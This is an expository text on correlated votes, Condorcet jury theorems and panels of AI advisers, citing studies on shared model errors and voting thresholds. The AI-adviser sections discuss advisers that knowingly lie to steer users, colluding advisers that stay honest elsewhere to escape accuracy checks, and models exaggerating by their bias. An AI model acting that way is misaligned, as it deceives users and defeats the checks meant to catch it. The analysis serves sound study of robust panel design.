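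## Correlated signals and the effective number of votes

The easiest information to get is often the same for everybody. If all the residents learn about flood risk from one newspaper, they save effort, but they also share the newspaper's mistakes. Most of the models so far rule this out by assuming that signals are independent given the state, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

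### Agreement and shared mistakes

People whose signals are independent given the state can still agree often, because competent people are often right. Two engineers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree in 82% of cases. They are both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that people copy each other or rely on the same source.

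A better test is to take cases where the truth later came out and count how often both engineers were wrong. Suppose this happened in 5% of cases instead of 1%. They would then agree 90% of the time, only slightly more than before, but their shared mistakes would be five times as common. The correlation between their votes, r, is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For two voters with the same accuracy, p, it is:

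r = (chance that both are wrong − (1 − p)²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

For these engineers, r is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44.

### What a correlated vote is worth

Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let v be the variance of a single vote. To find the variance of the sum of N votes, add v for each vote and rv for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

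The average of M independent votes has a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Nine votes with a correlation of 0.44 count as about two. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no number of these votes can count as more than 2.3. Even a slight correlation matters in a large group:

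| Correlation | 9 votes count as | 100 votes count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Karge relates these correlations to a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses her own judgment. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation is the square of that probability. Copying the leader one time in ten produces a correlation of 0.01, and copying two times in three produces 0.44.

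The effective number describes how much the average varies, but it can be a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Suppose the voters and their leader are each right 70% of the time. If voters copy her 25% of the time, their effective number cannot exceed 16. But even when she is wrong, about 52.5% of a large electorate votes correctly, so the majority is almost always right. The majority among 16 or so independent voters would be right only about 95% of the time.

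If voters copy the leader 40% of the time, only 42% of them vote correctly when she is wrong. The majority in a very large electorate then always repeats her verdict and is right 70% of the time. The formula gives about six effective independent votes, but six independent votes would do much better than that. The majority starts to always follow the leader when voters copy her about 29% of the time, which is a correlation of only 0.08.

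Adding voters can make this second group less accurate. Nine voters are right 78% of the time, because they sometimes overrule a mistaken leader by chance, but 101 voters are right only about 72% of the time. In another model of positively correlated votes, Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a jury can reduce its accuracy up to a certain size but improves it after that.

### When correlation helps

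Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) is an early and influential treatment of this problem. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha derived conditions on voters' average competence and overall dependence under which a majority still does better than the average voter. He also showed that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate, even if some voters are poorly informed. Two newspapers with opposite slants might produce this dependence if the stories that mislead one paper's readers make the other's more likely to be right.

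Three voters who are each right 60% of the time show how much the pattern of mistakes matters:

| Pattern of mistakes | Correlation between two votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two are right in 90% of cases, and none in 10% | −0.25 | 90% |
| Mistakes are independent | 0 | 65% |
| All three are right in 40% of cases, and only one in 60% | 0.17 | 40% |
| All three are always right or wrong together | 1 | 60% |

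The first group is so accurate because it wastes few correct votes. A majority needs only two, and this group never has a third. The third group wastes many because it has three correct votes in some cases and only one in the rest. It is less accurate than a group whose members always vote alike, even though its votes are much less correlated. Pairwise correlation alone therefore does not determine how accurate a majority will be. Kaniovski calculated the highest and lowest accuracy a jury could have, given its members' competence and the dependence between their votes.

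### One source that misleads everyone

Suppose that in 10% of cases all the residents rely on the same misleading evidence and vote the wrong way, and that otherwise their votes are independent and 70% accurate. A majority of 11 residents is then right 83% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 90% of the time. Adding more residents can't raise accuracy above 90%, because they would all be misled in the same 10% of cases. The majority in a very large town will be wrong even if the evidence leads only 55% of residents to the wrong answer.

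Using several sources of information can help a group, but the benefit depends on how it counts votes. Suppose a large town has three newspapers, each read by a different third of the residents, and each newspaper independently misleads all its readers in 10% of cases. Residents who aren't misled are 70% accurate. If one newspaper misleads its readers, only 47% of the town votes correctly, so a simple majority is wrong whenever any of the three fails, which is 27% of the time. With a single newspaper, the town would be wrong only 10% of the time. But if each newspaper's readers first chose an answer by majority, and the town then adopted the answer chosen by at least two of the three groups, it would be wrong less than 3% of the time. A simple majority of all residents would do equally well if those who weren't misled were 80% accurate, since they could then outvote the readers of one misleading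 newspaper.

Strategic voting can make a shared source more harmful. *Correlation in Voting*, a 2024 registration of an experiment planned by researchers at Essex and Bath, considers a large election in which voters' information is correlated and might be worthless. Good information would usually give one side a clear lead, so a voter who assumes that her vote is pivotal infers that the information is probably worthless. She then follows her own bias, however small, and the election fails to aggregate information. The lurid trials in models like Mandler's mislead jurors in a similar way, because a tie is likely only when the evidence is poor.

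### When unanimity is too good to be true

If fourteen voters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all of them will be wrong about five times in 100 million. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels this size in which each member's hidden score determined whether that member was right. A correlation of 0.2 between these scores raised the chance that everyone was wrong to about 0.05%, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 1.5%.

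Correlation makes unanimity weaker evidence, and the possibility of a hidden fault can make it weaker than a divided vote. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrated this with police line-ups. Drawing on an experiment with simulated crimes, they assumed that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They also supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that every witness then picks him with a probability of 90%, guilty or not. With guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt is:

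| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | If no line-ups are biased | If 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | Over 99.99% | 52% |

Once three witnesses have all identified the same suspect, each further identification makes his guilt less likely. Thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty man from a fair line-up about one time in 5,000, but they would all pick the suspect from a biased one about a quarter of the time. Their unanimity therefore makes it about 96% likely that the line-up was biased, in which case the identifications are not evidence of guilt. If only ten of the thirteen had picked him, guilt would be 98% likely, because three dissents are very unlikely in a biased line-up.

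These figures depend on the bias being very strong and affecting every witness. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still carries some information, confidence falls at first but rises again once there are enough results. Yet even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

### A court that acquits on a unanimous vote

Under ancient Jewish law, a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges voted to convict him. Gunn and colleagues suggested that this rule made statistical sense because unanimity could reveal a fault in the proceedings. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines a more specific danger, that somebody powerful has captured the court.

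In his model, a free bench has n judges who vote independently and are each right with probability p. With probability λ, however, the bench is captured and convicts unanimously whatever the evidence. A divided vote can come only from a free bench, so k votes to convict multiply the odds of guilt by (p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ, as in the standard model. A unanimous vote multiplies them by:

((1 − λ)pⁿ + λ) ÷ ((1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ)

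Suppose that five judges are each right 70% of the time and that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. A four-to-one vote to convict makes guilt 93% likely. If the bench is captured 5% of the time, a unanimous vote to convict makes guilt only 80% likely. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote if the chance of capture is above about 1.2%. The Jewish court usually had 23 judges for capital cases. An uncaptured bench of that size would convict a guilty man unanimously only about once in 3,700 trials, so even a 1% chance of capture would make a unanimous vote almost no evidence of guilt.

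Refusing to convict on a unanimous vote can also deter capture. Someone who wants a particular person convicted gains nothing by forcing all the judges to agree, and must pay extra to arrange a convincing dissent. Dewan shows that the rule deters capture if this extra cost makes the scheme unprofitable. He argues that the court's procedure made the cost high, because scribes recorded the judges' reasons and the judges reconsidered the case overnight.

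Honest judges can get around the rule more easily. They vote in order, so if all the others have voted to convict, the last judge can secure the conviction by voting to acquit. This lets honest judges convict even when they all think the defendant is guilty, but it also means that a lone vote to acquit may come from a judge who has no doubts. How well the rule protects defendants therefore depends heavily on a captor being unable to arrange the same dissent easily.

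Dewan limits his argument to captors who need a guaranteed conviction, as in the Moscow show trials. A government that packs a court to win a stream of cases needs only a reliable majority. His example is Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015, where some judges continued to dissent on the record. The statistical argument also may not be the historical reason for the rule. Gunn and colleagues quote a Talmudic passage that requires sentencing to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

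Unanimity can be suspicious even if nobody has captured the group. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers voters whose errors are more strongly correlated when a proposal is bad than when it is good. Unanimous approval can then be a sign that the proposal is bad. For example, one persuasive but false claim might have convinced everyone.

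### Do people allow for correlation?

To interpret a vote correctly, people must notice when several reports share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this by paying participants to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent signal. One group of participants saw all four signals. The other saw A's signal and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group knew how these reports were produced, so they could work out the original four signals and make the same estimate as the first group.

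In one round, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these numbers gives 9.88, which is too high because A's high signal counts several times. On average, participants in this group gave A's signal too much weight and earned less as a result. Most corrected for the repetition either fully or hardly at all, and those who failed to correct tended to average the numbers they saw. Enke and Zimmermann report that the median participant in this group scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none.

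Higher pay barely improved this score, but the neglect essentially disappeared in a simpler problem with only two messages to combine. Most participants also solved the original problem correctly when they worked with both the correlated and the uncorrelated versions, which drew their attention to the repeated signal. Most participants could therefore do the arithmetic, and their main difficulty was noticing the repetition and seeing what to do about it.

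The correlation was unusually easy to notice in the experiment because the instructions explained exactly how the computers produced each message. A mayor who hears from a hundred residents usually doesn't know which of them read the same newspaper. She could ask them where they got their information as well as what they think, and count each repeated source only once.

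## Panels of AI advisers

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. A mayor can now ask several of them the same question and follow the answer that most of them give. Organisations use panels like this to check facts, review computer code and grade the work of other models. They hope, as Condorcet did, that different advisers will make different mistakes. But many models learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistakes, and the mayor can't identify their shared sources by asking each model what it read.

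### Errors, shared habits and lies

An AI adviser may give a wrong answer because of an honest error that the other advisers are unlikely to repeat. It may share a bias with them because their developers trained them in similar ways. Or it may know the right answer and give a different one to lead the user to a decision they wouldn't want. Majority voting corrects only honest, independent errors.

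Suppose nine advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. If a shared habit leads all nine to the same wrong answer, adding more advisers with that habit won't correct it. If three of the nine work together to get a wrong decision, at least five of the other six must be right to outvote them, which happens only 66% of the time if those six err independently. The three could also answer honestly on every question except the one they care about, so testing their past accuracy wouldn't expose them.

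### Which assumptions carry over

The jurors in the earlier models noticed different things at the trial, but several copies of one AI model that read the same file have no private clues. Their answers differ only because the software picks words partly at random. A user can create more separate signals by giving each adviser different documents. A very capable adviser might know the answer outright, as Rubanov's senders apparently do, and the user would then consult several only to guard against lies.

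In most of the theory, the receiver knows the senders' biases, or at least how those biases vary across the group. Users rarely know this about AI advisers, and the developers may not either. This matters because correcting for bias requires precise knowledge of it, as in the flood-wall poll.

Strategic voters also need to know that they are voting and under what rule. An AI adviser often sees only the question. Unless it guesses that it is on a panel, it can't consider how the others must have voted for its own vote to be pivotal. Sincere voting, the assumption that Austen-Smith and Banks questioned, is therefore easier to defend for AI panels than for juries. But sincere advisers won't compensate for a bad voting rule, so the designer has to choose a good one.

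A user can more easily commit to a decision rule when software applies it. A program can act as the trusted mediator that Best and colleagues described, and reject a proposal that every adviser praised even though the user would be tempted to accept it. However, a user who can edit the program or run the panel again hasn't committed herself. The threat of rejection deters exaggeration only if the advisers know the rule and care about the decision. A designer therefore must choose between hiding the rule, which makes strategic voting harder, and announcing it, which gives strategic advisers a reason to be honest.

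### How much models' errors overlap

Researchers have tested independence more thoroughly than the other assumptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance.

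Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies, so replacing weak advisers with strong ones may make a panel's errors less independent. Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their answers correct when it shared their mistakes.

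*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure and the earlier 60% come from different tests, so they don't show that the overlap in errors is growing.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel is weakened by overlap among its members. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

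The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, while Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time.

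Some of this comes from a shared habit of answering "contradiction" too often. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. Two similar tasks gave effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. The table compares the panels with their best members.

| Test | Models | Majority right | Best single model right |
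|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main task | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second task | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third task | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the panels, because it picks the best model after seeing the results. The best model also varied from task to task, so a user would need questions with known answers to find it. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, established methods of combining votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate judges, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers.

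*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports similar overlap in 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models checked facts, solutions to maths problems, computer code, and answers that might contain common misconceptions. The study estimated correlations between the hidden scores that determine each vote, which averaged about 0.6 for downloadable models from different families. If models are 80% accurate, that implies a correlation of about 0.37 between their votes, close to Kohli's figure. In the study's simplest statistical model, a majority of infinitely many such advisers would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one adviser.

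### Choosing how many votes to require

A designer can still improve a panel of correlated advisers by changing the number of votes required for approval. Suppose five independent advisers each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, half of all proposals are good, and approving a bad proposal is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Requiring four votes instead of three reduces the expected harm by about 31%.

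The same study chose thresholds using half of its test items and measured the results on the other half. Its measure of harm averaged 60.3 under simple majority. Choosing the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, while treating the votes as independent, lowered the average to 52.5. Also accounting for correlation between votes lowered it to 50.8 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. More than four fifths of the improvement came from considering the harm of each kind of mistake, which requires estimates of how often each adviser makes each kind but no measurement of correlation.

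### More copies of the same model

Asking one model repeatedly is cheaper than assembling a varied panel, but the votes are far more alike. In that study, the hidden scores of copies of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three copies did almost no better than a single copy.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain why. For any given question, the copies' answers are independent draws, but every draw comes from the same distribution. Adding copies therefore makes the vote settle on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. The correlation between two copies across many questions depends on how much the model's accuracy varies from one question to the next:

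correlation = variance of accuracy across questions ÷ (average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy))

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on the other half. One copy is then right 55% of the time overall, and the correlation between two copies' errors is about 0.49. A large panel of copies that decides by majority vote gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 50%.

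Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small models, each in teams of up to 30 copies. On school maths problems, the chance that at least one copy found the right answer rose from 34% for a single copy to 54% for 30, but voting captured almost none of this gain. Averaging also did little for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, raising the share within a factor of ten of the recorded answer only from 31.6% to 33.4%. About 87% of the squared error came from the model's typical error on each question, which averaging more copies can't remove.

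Extra copies of a model are useful when the user can check answers, because only one copy then needs to be correct. They can also help correct occasional errors on questions that the model usually gets right. But they offer little protection against deliberate misreporting, because copies are likely to share the model's aims. The mayor's scheme of believing any two of the three engineers who agreed would fail if all three were copies with a common reason to lie. If the copies reasoned strategically, adding more could even make them less honest, as in polls about how much to spend. A user should also check that advisers running in parallel are separate and can't exchange messages.

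### When the advisers disagree

Users who consult several advisers will often see them disagree, even when the panel works well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* calculates how often at least two advisers will be on each side. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, this happens about 95% of the time, although the majority is right 94% of the time (if a coin toss breaks ties).

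The user should revise that 94% once she sees the vote. After an 8–6 split, the majority is right only 85% of the time, because a surplus of two votes gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. She is therefore right to trust the panel less after such a split, which occurs in about 15% of cases.

The paper also compares how quickly disagreement and accuracy increase as a panel grows. If each adviser is at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, splits become more likely as the panel grows, starting at 14 advisers for an accuracy of 70% and at six for 60%. These figures assume that advisers err independently, so they are a useful benchmark. If a real panel splits less often than expected, and easy questions or differences in accuracy don't explain it, the advisers probably share errors.

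Some disagreement would disappear if advisers with little to contribute abstained. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models advisers that answer practice questions, learn how often they are right, and vote on the final question only if they are confident enough in their accuracy. An adviser that starts with no information about its accuracy and gets three of five practice questions right should be about 66% confident that it does better than a coin toss. It would vote if the rule required 50% confidence and abstain if the rule required 75%.

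Karge extended Condorcet's theorem to groups of this kind and tested the results in simulations, though not with language models. The analysis again assumes that the advisers' errors are independent. If they shared a misconception on the final question, their practice results could still make them all confident enough to vote. The rule also depends only on an adviser's own record, but because of the swing voter's curse, even a fairly accurate voter can have reason to defer to better-informed ones.

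### Discussion between models

Jurors with the same aims can pool their evidence through discussion. Copies of a model have no separate evidence to pool, but they can read each other's reasoning. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let five copies see each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 34% to 62%. The gain was almost the same with one peer as with 29.

Much of the second-round improvement probably came from reasoning before answering rather than from the peers. The first-round instructions asked for an answer before the reasons, so most of the models had their first chance to reason beforehand in the second round. On questions that called for rough estimates, where intermediate steps are hard to check, revision changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

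Discussion can also spread errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research in which debate made models conform. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied cases where several models repeat the same faulty reasoning and outvote one that is right. Their system finds the step where the models' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the evidence on each side. They trained this model not to favour an answer just because more advisers support it.

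The system was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average. On school maths problems where only a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. Asking a model to judge the answers without this structure did no better than majority voting. Yang and colleagues used small models and mostly tested problems with checkable steps, which resemble the evidence that some jurors could prove. The method may be less useful for forecasts or matters of judgment, where a false claim is harder to expose.

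In other cases, discussion changes very little. The models in *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) played the members of a twelve-person jury, and 17 of the 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. When the researchers stopped assigning the jurors' initial votes, juries of GPT-4o still averaged less than one vote change per trial. But there were only three trials for each model and set of instructions, and the jurors played characters, so these results may be weak evidence of how the same models would behave as advisers.

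### Do models vote strategically?

Few experiments have tested whether language models behave like the strategic senders in these theories. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) came close by putting eight language models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's single biased adviser. Each model saw the state, a number between 0 and 1, and sent a message to a receiver. It scored best if the receiver's action exceeded the state by a set amount, the bias. With a bias of 0.12, a sender in equilibrium can credibly say only whether the state is above or below 0.26.

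The models usually announced the state plus their bias, except for one that often ignored the required format. For example, with a bias of 0.12, a model following this strategy would announce 0.52 when the state was 0.40. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its score.

The exaggeration didn't help the models, because the receiver was a statistical procedure that had been fitted to other messages and the true states behind them, so it could subtract the bias. But if a user took the number at face value, an adviser that added its bias would get exactly the decision it was biased towards. Exaggeration is therefore harmless only if the user knows the bias or has enough past cases to estimate it.

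When the researchers told the eight models how many intervals the equilibrium had, four models designed to reason before answering named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. None of the eight used this strategy unprompted, but it would have lowered their scores. Against this receiver, switching to the two-interval message at a bias of 0.12 would raise the sender's average loss from 0.014 to 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that their results therefore don't show what models would do if vagueness improved their scores.

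Other tests are further from the theory of panels. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) put 18 models into two-player games and measured how often they misrepresented their chosen move to the other player. Such a player lies about what it intends to do, whereas a dishonest adviser lies about evidence. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues designed a test of strategic voting with 600 small elections, but published only reference scores for simple strategies, not results for language models. The voter in their test also sees all the other ballots, so it doesn't need to infer anything from being pivotal.

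None of these experiments gives several models private clues and conflicting aims and then lets their votes decide the outcome. The claim that misaligned AI advisers would misreport in the ways this theory predicts therefore rests on argument rather than experimental evidence.

### Do different biases cancel out?

If advisers just add fixed biases to honest estimates, averaging removes the biases only if they add up to zero. Three advisers with biases of +$20 million, +$5 million and −$10 million would leave the average $5 million too high. If the advisers anticipated the averaging and responded to each other, they could each exaggerate to offset the others, as Rausser and colleagues described, and destroy most of the information.

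Opposing biases can still help when advisers compete. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed that competing misaligned advisers can serve a user as well as a perfectly aligned one would. Their main condition is that the user's aims are close to a weighted average of the advisers' aims. In their example, a doctor consults several AI models, each of which favours one company's drugs but otherwise shares the doctor's aim of good treatment. If every relevant company has a model, the favouritism cancels out in the average, which leaves the doctor's aim.

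In the flood-wall example with squared losses, the condition holds if one adviser wants to spend more than the mayor and another wants to spend less. Their biases needn't be equal in size. If they are +$30 million and −$10 million, the mayor's aim is an average of theirs that gives the second adviser three times as much weight as the first.

The mayor doesn't need to calculate this average or to average the advice. Suppose each adviser could tell her enough to make the best decision, but she makes a worse one. Because her aims are a weighted average of theirs, at least one adviser must also prefer the best decision. That adviser would gain by informing her fully, so the worse decision can't be an equilibrium.

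This argument requires the user to know how each adviser responds to the evidence. In the model, companies commit to their advisers' behaviour in advance, for example by releasing a fixed version, and the user knows these commitments. That is a much stronger assumption than cheap talk, in which an adviser's claim to be telling her everything would not be credible.

Collina and colleagues tested whether their condition is plausible by having a language model play the user and rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. They created up to 100 advisers by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted combination of advisers matched the user much more closely than any single adviser did, and they found the same pattern when they compared models' survey answers with those of real people. However, the advisers' instructions were all variations on the user's, so their errors probably fell on different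 sides of the target. The weights were also chosen to match the user as closely as possible, so the test shows that a good combination exists, but not that a simple average would be one.

The condition fails when every adviser is biased in the same direction. If all the companies profit from longer conversations, for instance, no weighted average of their aims will match the aims of a user who wants a short answer. Adding more such companies wouldn't help, but adding one adviser with the opposite interest might.

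Combining different models can also reduce honest errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five different models made better rough estimates than its members did alone. On questions with one right answer, though, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member. Neither result shows that the models' aims differ in ways that offset each other, and a user who relies on competition between models needs evidence of this.
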